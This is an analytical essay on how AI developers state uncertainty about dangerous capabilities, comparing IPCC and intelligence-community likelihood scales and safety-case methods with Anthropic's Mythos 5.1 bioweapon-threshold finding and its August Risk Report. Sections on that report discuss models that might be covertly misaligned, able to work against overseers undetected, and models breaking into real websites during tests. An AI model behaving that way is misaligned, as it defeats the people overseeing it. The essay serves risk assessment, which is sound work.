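Suppose a developer writes, "It is very unlikely that the model has crossed CB-2 (low confidence)." The IPCC's rules discourage such a sentence but don't clearly forbid it. It could mean that the assessors, having considered everything, put the probability below 10% but think that one good experiment might change their minds. It could also mean that their analysis puts the probability below 10% but they don't really trust the analysis.

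In the latter case they should change the figure. Say that the analysis gives 5% if feasibility scores for written plans predict success in a laboratory. The assessors think there is a 30% chance that the scores don't predict it, in which case they would put the probability of a crossing at 40%. Their overall probability is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%,

which is "unlikely" but no longer "very unlikely". Assessors should include doubts of this kind in the likelihood first. The confidence level can then tell readers how much the likelihood might move as evidence comes in.

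On the IPCC's scale, "We have low confidence that the model is above the threshold" means only that the support for "above" is weak. The sentence can mislead readers because, in everyday English, it sounds like a polite way of saying that the model is probably below. A team with almost no evidence could have low confidence that the model is above the threshold and low confidence that it is below. The probabilities of "above" and "below" can't both be low, because they have to add up to 100%.

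### Ice sheets and other outcomes that cannot be ruled out

The IPCC's nearest equivalent to an unseen capability is the rapid loss of ice from Antarctica and Greenland. Warm seawater could undermine ice that rests on the sea floor, and tall ice cliffs might then collapse under their own weight. Scientists disagree about how fast this could happen, and modern records contain no example of ice loss on the scale that worries them.

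In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s, excluding future rapid changes in ice flow because it knew too little about them. It disclosed the omission and warned that the top of the range was not an upper bound, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Nuclear engineers would call this completeness uncertainty, although here the IPCC knew what was missing.

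The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, with medium confidence. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". It also described what would have to happen for the sea to rise that far, such as floating ice shelves breaking up earlier than expected. The IPCC calls this kind of description a storyline, meaning a physically plausible course of events to which it need not attach a probability.

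The IPCC's "cannot be ruled out" is more informative than the same phrase in most system cards, because the IPCC says how large the rise could be, by when, under which emissions and why. The risk of a rise above the likely range is also larger than it may seem, because "likely" can mean a probability as low as 66%. If the remaining 34% is split evenly above and below the range, there is a 17% chance that sea level rises more than 1.01 metres, before allowing for the processes the IPCC understands least.

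Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution (its unlikely extremes) because a rare outcome can matter most if its effects are large or irreversible. They advise authors to normally leave out findings with low or very low confidence, but allow them, with an explanation, in areas of major concern, which would surely include novel biological weapons.

### What readers think the words mean

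The psychologist David Budescu has spent years testing whether people understand the IPCC's likelihood terms. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reported an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the writers intended. Some volunteers had no guide to the terms, some could look them up in the IPCC's table, and others saw percentages printed in the sentences. Even with the table, people often gave estimates outside the official ranges, but printed percentages brought their estimates closer.

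Five years later, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with about 11,000 people, in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages, for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Each person interpreted eight sentences. Readers typically took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%. Across the languages, they placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between one term and the next. Interpretations in different languages also became more alike.

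The researchers had asked these people what the authors meant, so their answers did not simply reflect disbelief in the IPCC. Among Americans, though, interpretations did vary with readers' politics and their beliefs about climate change. Printed numbers helped whatever those beliefs were.

A developer that uses such words without numbers should expect readers to interpret them as probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. A warning that a model has "very likely" crossed a threshold will sound milder, and an assurance that a crossing is "very unlikely" will sound weaker. Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention evidence that readers adjust their interpretation to how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability in a sentence about rain and another in a sentence about a pandemic.

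Printing the official range works less well for the broad terms. A reader can still take "likely (66–100%)" to mean anything from two chances in three to near certainty. In written advice to the IPCC in 2016, Budescu proposed letting authors print a narrower range when the data justified it. For example, if "likely" meant 60–85% by default, they could write "likely (65–75%)".

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues also questioned the numerical ranges assigned to likelihood words. They derived ranges from how people already use the words, and found that readers understood these better than the official scales in both fields. The drawback is that a developer using this method would have to test its readers before publishing a scale.

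### The intelligence community's scale

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". They had all agreed to the sentence, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Half a century later the problem had not gone away. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how well analysts express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, sets the present scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

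| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability | Narrowest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely up to 10%, then unlikely |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely up to 33%, then about as likely as not |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | About as likely as not up to 66%, then likely |
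| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Likely up to 90%, then very likely |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Extremely likely |

The same word can therefore mean different things to a climate scientist and an intelligence analyst. The outside review of Anthropic's September determination, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, says the model is "unlikely" to have crossed CB-2 but gives no probability. An IPCC author would read this as a probability of at most 33%, and an intelligence analyst as 20% to 45%.

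The intelligence ranges meet at their edges but do not overlap, so each term has a lower limit as well as an upper one. In the earlier cost-loss example, a developer should apply perfect safeguards if the probability of a crossing is above 2%. "Very unlikely" on the intelligence scale means at least 5%, so the safeguards are worth applying. On the IPCC's scale it means 0 to 10%, so the term alone does not show whether the probability is above 2%. However, the intelligence scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, where some of the most serious AI risks may lie.

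ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "Very unlikely, low confidence" would have to become two sentences, which gives the writer room to explain what the confidence level refers to. Other ODNI rules would also suit a system card. Analysts must explain how a judgement differs from the previous one and, where appropriate, say what new information would change it. They should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong.

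### Criticisms of the IPCC's system

Even the IPCC's authors have trouble distinguishing its scales of likelihood and confidence. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood counted the terms used in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice, and interviewed authors. Janzwood traced much of the inconsistency in how they used the scales to two different interpretations of the framework. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues could lead to either. It says that most findings will carry either a confidence level or a likelihood, which suggests that authors choose one. But it also lets authors leave out high confidence when they state a likelihood, which suggests that every likelihood has a confidence level, even if it isn't stated.

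The reports also use the scales unevenly. Physical scientists state likelihoods much more often than the authors who assess policies. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a group with thousands of climate simulations can calculate a probability, whereas a group comparing carbon taxes in different countries often can't. Janzwood also found that the same authors used the terms differently in their chapters and in the widely read summaries, which is harder to defend. The Mythos 5.1 system card has a similar fault, since Anthropic attaches "some uncertainty" to the CB-2 finding in the executive summary but omits the phrase when it restates the finding a few pages later.

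In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which treat probability as a long-run proportion, and others with Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood measures only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method of scoring. If so, readers should not treat "likely" as betting odds without further thought. An AI developer can avoid this problem by stating that its own likelihood figures are the assessors' degrees of belief.

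The most worrying criticism is that experts will settle on a view because they are working as a group. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stick too closely to earlier estimates. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to play down how little it knew about ice sheets. The confidence scale can make this worse because agreement is one of its two inputs. Experts who talk each other into the same mistake will rate agreement as "high", which will raise their confidence in it.

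As a remedy, the note suggests that each author write down a private judgement before the discussion, as in the expert elicitation described earlier, but only as "one possible way". As further protection, outside experts comment on the drafts, authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. Governments approve the summary line by line, normally by consensus, but the authors decide on the confidence levels. AI developers could easily publish review comments in the same way, with some deletions for security.

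### Changes for the seventh assessment

The IPCC is now writing its seventh assessment, and experts reviewed the first draft of its physical science report between August and October 2026. The IPCC does not seem to have replaced the 2010 note. Its *Background material* (2026), a February workshop paper that the panel has not endorsed, still cites the note as the source of the confidence scale.

The paper proposes supplementing the note with GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate a body of evidence. GRADE asks about five possible problems:

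- bias in the studies
- inconsistent results
- indirect evidence, such as a study of different patients or outcomes
- imprecise estimates
- missing studies that nobody published.

In medicine, evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", and assessors lower the rating for each serious problem. This records why a rating is low, which the IPCC's grid does not automatically do. Miersch and colleagues have a similar aim in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026). They object that confidence statements under the present framework are often based on expert judgement rather than a transparent, repeatable process, and they propose basing them on systematic reviews of the evidence.

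That proposal suits climate policy, which has a large literature to review. Only a few studies are relevant to CB-2, so developers would gain more from GRADE's list of questions. Physical scientists on the IPCC have held a three-day workshop on high-impact events and tipping points. The workshop may lead to better ways of reporting outcomes like rapid ice loss.

### Rewriting the finding on Mythos 5.1

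Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", and added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." Somebody could have written that whether they put the probability of a crossing at 2% or 40%. The example below shows how a fuller version might read. All its figures, including the number of assessors, are illustrative, and Anthropic has not published a probability for this finding.

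> We compared well-resourced teams that have Mythos 5.1 but no world-leading specialist with well-resourced teams that have such a specialist but only the AI models of 2023. We count Mythos 5.1 as above CB-2 if, within two years, the first kind of team would succeed at least half as often as the second in developing and deploying a novel weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19. Mythos 5.1 is unlikely (3–15%) to be above CB-2, which means an 85–97% probability that it is below. The range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate of ten assessors, who each wrote down an answer before any discussion. Our confidence in this range is low, based on limited evidence and medium agreement. The model rarely produced new ideas, and its plans were too optimistic. However, few experts took part, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and no outside group checked our conclusion before release.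 We will reassess by December 1, or sooner if any expert rates the model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

The first paragraph nearly passes the clarity test. "At least half as often" is arbitrary, but readers can see it and argue with it. The comparison also follows Anthropic's wording of CB-2 and its example of a 2023 baseline.

"Unlikely" is the narrowest IPCC term that covers the whole range, since "very unlikely" stops at 10%. On the intelligence scale, "unlikely" starts at 20%, which is above the whole range, so the percentages need to appear alongside the word. Each assessor's figure should already allow for the possibility that the tests are misleading. Readers can then take the low confidence as a warning that a laboratory trial could move the range a long way.

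GRADE's questions support that rating. The evidence is indirect because it comes from written plans and an exercise on crop disease, and it is imprecise because so few people took part. The chemists' ratings were inconsistent. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and the outside reviewers found no sign that it had asked a third party to assess the chemical and biological evidence. Two serious problems would be enough to lower a rating from "high" to "low".

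This statement would also help explain Anthropic's decision to release the model with expanded safeguards. With the invented costs from the earlier example, half-effective safeguards were the cheapest choice when the probability of a crossing was between 4% and 20%. Nearly all of the 3–15% range lies within those limits, so the decision would follow from the estimate. The phrase "some uncertainty" supports releasing the model no better than it supports holding it back.

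An IPCC author could object that a finding with limited evidence and medium agreement should not have a likelihood. The note has no explicit rule for that combination, but its other rules suggest the same conclusion, since they allow the probability of an event to be given only for findings with high confidence. The IPCC can be strict because governments make the decisions later, with other advice. A developer has to decide whether to release its model, and it acts on some view of the probability even if it doesn't write that view down.

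Developers may worry more about publicity. A newspaper could report a "15% chance that AI can build a new bioweapon" without mentioning the lower figure or the low confidence. The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary shows that this danger is real, and a company facing lawsuits has a reason to prefer vague wording. But vague wording hides changes from readers. If the probability for the next model rose to 10–30%, Anthropic could still say that it held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

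## Confidence in an argument made of many claims

The rewritten finding on Mythos 5.1 gives one range for the whole question, but the conclusion that the model is below CB-2 depends on several separate claims. An assessor could be fairly sure of each claim and still have good reason to doubt that they are all true. Suppose the argument needs all five of these:

1. Testers got the model to show nearly all its ability.
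2. The experts who rated its help were good judges of it.
3. Plans that experts find unfeasible on paper would also fail in a laboratory.
4. The released model is not much more capable than the variant that the testers used.
5. Nobody will find a much better way to use the model before the next assessment.

If an argument is made of five independent claims and the assessor is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

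If five claims each have a 90% chance of being true but are not independent, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the claims are either all true or all false, and 50% if no two of them can be false at once, because the five 10% chances of error then add up. An assessor who doesn't know how the claims are related can therefore say only that the chance is at least 50%.

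None of these figures is the probability that the model is below the threshold. If a claim is false, the argument fails, but the model may still be below the threshold. Suppose that without the argument, the assessor would put the probability that the model has crossed the threshold at 20%. If the argument has a 41% chance of failing, the probability of a crossing is 0.41 × 20%, or about 8%.

An outside reviewer can likewise accept a conclusion without accepting the whole argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the sub-claims weak.

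### Safety cases and Assurance 2.0

Engineers in several industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They split the main claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keep splitting until each sub-claim rests directly on evidence such as a test result. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

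An AI developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause it but can be trusted not to. A developer that determines a model is below a capability threshold is making the first kind of argument, an inability argument.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. It requires that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. "The model failed our tests, so it lacks the ability" does not meet this requirement, because the tests may have been poor. The developer has to add the claim that a model with the ability would have passed. This doesn't remove the doubt about the tests, but it makes the assumption explicit so that others can examine it. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons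 to doubt some part of the argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. The argument's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

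Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the argument using a variation of the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, with language models in place of human experts. Using models makes the exercise easy for outsiders to repeat, though the estimates can still be wrong even if they are repeatable.

They then combined the probabilities for a small fragment of the case with seven components. They did this in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts. Either way, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for the fragment. The methods agree because small doubts rarely coincide, so it hardly matters whether one allows for overlap. The requirement gets stricter as the argument grows:

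| Confidence wanted in the top claim | Needed in each of 5 claims | Each of 7 | Each of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 99.986% | 99.998% |

Barrett and colleagues think confidence as high as 99.3% in a claim would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and they expect a full safety case to be harder still. It would also be hard to show that this confidence was calibrated, because by the 3/*n* rule an assessor would have to judge about 430 claims held at that level without a mistake.

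The wording of the claims causes part of the difficulty. Hardly anyone could be 99.3% sure that a capable model poses "no risk" of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. It is easier to be confident in this weaker claim, and readers learn more from its numbers than from the word "unacceptable".

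A developer can also support the same claim with more than one argument. If two independent arguments each have a 59% chance of being sound, there is an 83% chance that at least one is. In practice, the arguments usually share a claim. If both rely on the claim that testers got the model to show nearly all its ability, and each has four separate claims besides, the chance falls to 79%. Adding more arguments that rely on the shared claim can't raise the chance above 90%, which is the confidence in that claim.

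Despite the trouble with the numbers, Barrett and colleagues recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0 as AI becomes more dangerous, because a systematic search for doubts produces better safety cases. They also want common guidelines for assessing confidence, and outsiders whose job is to challenge the argument. Developers should decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each would weaken the argument, how likely it is to be valid, and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues prefer diagrams to text for executives, who may have little technical background.

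### The argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a long argument of this type about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if the computation could affect the model's behavior and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic lists. It is "pervasive" if it shows up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

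Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds, and assesses whether each exists, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would stop the harm. Its ratings come from five of its eight main claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would anyone stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No rating | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
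| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the next column | "Low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

The remaining claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1), that the list of eight routes is sufficient (Claim 7), and that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low (Claim 8).

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the total. As Mowshowitz points out, this is true by definition, and the difficulty is measuring the terms.

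There seem to be no published numbers for Anthropic's ratings "low" and "somewhat likely". Neither term is on the IPCC's scale, which defines "very unlikely" (at most 10%) and "likely" (at least 66%). Two readers could therefore accept all of Anthropic's ratings but attach different numbers to them. To keep the arithmetic simple, both readers in this example treat all catastrophes as equally bad, so that expected harm becomes a probability.

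| What the reader has to put a number on | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, where expected harm is "low" | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment ("very unlikely") | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that such misalignment causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes (no rating) | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that nobody stops the harm, where stopping it is "likely" | 5% | 34% |
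| Chance that nobody stops the harm, where stopping it is "somewhat likely" | 20% | 50% |

The two totals, with the rows in the same order as before, are

- lower: (0.1% × 5%) + (0.1% × 10% × 20%) + (0.1% × 5%) = 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,000
- higher: (5% × 34%) + (10% × 100% × 50%) + (5% × 34%) = 8.4%, or about 1 in 12.

The higher total is 700 times the lower one. Some of the readers' numbers are extreme, but no wording Anthropic has published would show that either reader is wrong. More than half of the higher total comes from pervasive misalignment, the row with a missing rating.

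### When claims share an assumption

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of the present models. It rates it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and how Anthropic trained the present models.

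Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and that each "unlikely" line alone would lower this to 25% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 40%. In odds, those are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 against. If the lines are independent, the odds multiply:

3 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 20 to 1 against, or about 5%.

That is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, even though no single line comes near it.

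The lines may not be independent, though. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false and the models did have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could work against their overseers without anyone noticing. A clean record would then be poor evidence. Suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, in which case all four lines are worthless and the probability of misalignment goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then

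0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%,

almost twice as high as before, and more than half of it comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false.

The same assumption affects the chance of stopping the harm. Say that nobody stops it 30% of the time if Claim 1 is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The average is 36%, which would fit Anthropic's "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Multiplying the two averages gives 9.5% × 36% = 3.4%. But this is a mistake, because misalignment is most probable in just the case where people are least able to stop it. Working out the two cases separately gives

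(0.9 × 5% × 30%) + (0.1 × 50% × 90%) ≈ 5.9%.

If pervasive misalignment exists, the chance that nobody stops the harm is 5.9/9.5, or about 62%. With these invented numbers, Claim 6 is false.

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for the same reason. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has detected it, then probably nobody has mitigated it either. Mowshowitz concedes that "somewhat likely" is not a strong claim.

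### The chance that the argument is flawed

The assessor in this example knew which assumption to worry about. An argument can also fail because of a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what this means for very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), and applied it to the safety of particle physics experiments. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

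P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety assessment normally reports only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported one. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in a million. Only a better check of the argument, or some independent reason to think the catastrophe unlikely, would lower it.

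The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in the safety assessment might be one in 10 or one in 100, and cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in 10 articles in two elite journals. The chance of an error is a ceiling on the risk, not an estimate of it, because the collider could be safe even if the assessment were flawed. But if the chance of a flaw were 1%, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a million, the risk would still be 10⁻⁸, which is 10³² times the figure Mangano gave.

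An action can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, because P(*X* | not *A*) can be tiny too. This answers some people's objection that the reasoning would rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can give a flawless argument that doing so is safe. People have dropped pencils countless times without a catastrophe, so a mistake in a proof of safety would be no reason to worry. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg do not claim that nobody can know a very small probability, since a lottery depends on knowing one.

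They also apply their reasoning to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example with the one-in-a-billion report, the risk would then be

0.9 × (one in a billion) + 0.1 × (one in a million) ≈ one in 10 million,

which is still about 100 times the reported figure.

A more serious problem for AI is that nobody has a good estimate of P(*X* | not *A*). There is no long record of harmless use for the newest models, and assessors who set Anthropic's argument aside would disagree about what risk remains. The correction therefore replaces one doubtful number with two guesses, though even rough guesses can show that a very small figure is not credible. The reader who arrived at 1 in 8,000 might allow a 5% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 3% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total would then be

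0.95 × 0.012% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.16%,

or about 1 in 600. The reader who arrived at 1 in 12 has much less reason to change the estimate, because it was never small compared with the chance of a flaw.

Anthropic has had to correct one rating, the "very low" biological risk it published in February, which suggests that the chance of a flaw is not tiny. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Better calculations about the platforms it did consider would not have revealed the mistake. One correction among a handful of ratings is too little evidence to estimate how often such arguments are flawed, but it would be surprising if only one in 1,000 had a serious flaw.

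Outside review should lower the chance of a flaw, depending on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad inference or a missing claim, but they can't easily tell whether a reported test took place as described.

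*Probing the Improbable* also recommends arguments that make testable predictions. For example, a developer that argues its testers brought out nearly all of a model's ability is predicting that other people with more time will not get much more out of the model. If they do, the argument has failed, and the developer finds out before any catastrophe.

### From "very low" to "low"

For most of a year, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as some form of "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic wrote "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying how much higher.

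In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models broke into real websites during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The Next Web reports that it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

It may seem odd to raise a risk rating because of uncertainty, but it follows from Anthropic's definition of risk as expected harm. Expected harm is a mean, so wider uncertainty about a small risk raises it, as with core melts. Suppose the incidents persuaded the reader in the earlier example that the chance of a serious flaw was 20% and not 5%. The total would rise from 0.16% to

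0.8 × 0.012% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 0.61%,

which is almost four times as high, although the argument itself still gives 1 in 8,000. "Likely" also leaves room for a 20% chance that the arguments do not support "very low". Anthropic could therefore believe that its arguments probably still hold and be right to raise the rating.

Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If a developer thought there was a 90% chance that its model had crossed a threshold and then learned that its tests were unreliable, it should lower that figure. Developers should therefore explain whether new doubts raise or lower their estimate. In this case they raise it, because the argument had brought the estimate close to zero and because the incidents are themselves some evidence that models act recklessly when the stakes are real.

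Mowshowitz agrees that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low", but argues that Anthropic's own claims already required at least that rating. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the total risk includes this one, so the total can't be "very low". Mowshowitz therefore rejects Anthropic's view that its arguments likely still support the older "very low" rating, and is inclined towards "medium".

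Anthropic could resolve the contradiction by saying that "low" in Claim 8 means "low or lower", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". But if "low" also includes "very low" in the overall rating, the August rating doesn't imply that the risk rose.

Even if every part had been "very low", the total might not have been. Suppose "very low" meant a probability below 0.5%. If each of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe had a probability of 0.1%, each would count as "very low", but together they would add up to 0.8%.

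The decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a Claude model's review of the draft, which Anthropic commissioned and published. Senior people argued on both sides. They may have disagreed about the risk itself or only about what to call it. Anthropic could find out by asking each of them for the probability that the argument is seriously flawed and the probability that a catastrophe would follow if it is.

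## The dispute over whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of research

Anthropic's staff could argue over "very low" and "low" partly because neither rating has a number. The company's threshold for automated AI research does have one, a doubling of the pace of progress. By August 2026, one of Anthropic's estimates of the speedup was just under 2. An estimate that close to the threshold can cross it after a small change in the data, even though the company's research has hardly changed.

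### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases.

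*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that Anthropic showed to METR. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

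The two versions don't contradict each other. If an estimate just under 2 is more likely too high than too low, the probability that the true figure is above 2 must be less than 50%. "Not yet" was therefore probably true, in Anthropic's own view. But readers of the public version would have taken it as a finding, while METR could see that Anthropic thought it might well be false. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic could also have written, "Our central estimate is just under 2, and we see a 40% probability that the true figure is higher." (The 40% is invented.)

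METR also used the word "plausible" in its November finding that the July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold even though the catastrophic risk was low. Neither METR nor Anthropic gave a probability. "Plausible" is not on the IPCC's likelihood scale or the intelligence community's, and it could mean 10% or 60%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research more directly between August 12 and October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

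METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR received the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them, which allowed it to place released and unreleased models on one timeline. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

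The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The difficulty assumption affects the index's scale. The harder analysts assume the hardest benchmarks are compared with the ones before, the more progress they attribute to a model that masters them. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

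When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Anthropic may also have made one large jump, without its pace changing as much as the trend line suggests. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually large model adds an extra 9. Progress that year is 19 points, or 1.9 times the usual amount, but the next year could be back to 10. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could support this explanation, with the jump at the first Mythos model. The newer internal models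 make it much less likely, because they continue the steeper trend.

A combination of a jump and faster progress is harder to rule out. The pseudonymous reader dprkay had a Claude model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Such a jump would help explain the 2.7-fold pace that Anterola and colleagues found for the months before Mythos Preview's release.

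METR relied on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a simpler claim, that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

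### The chance that the figure is above 2

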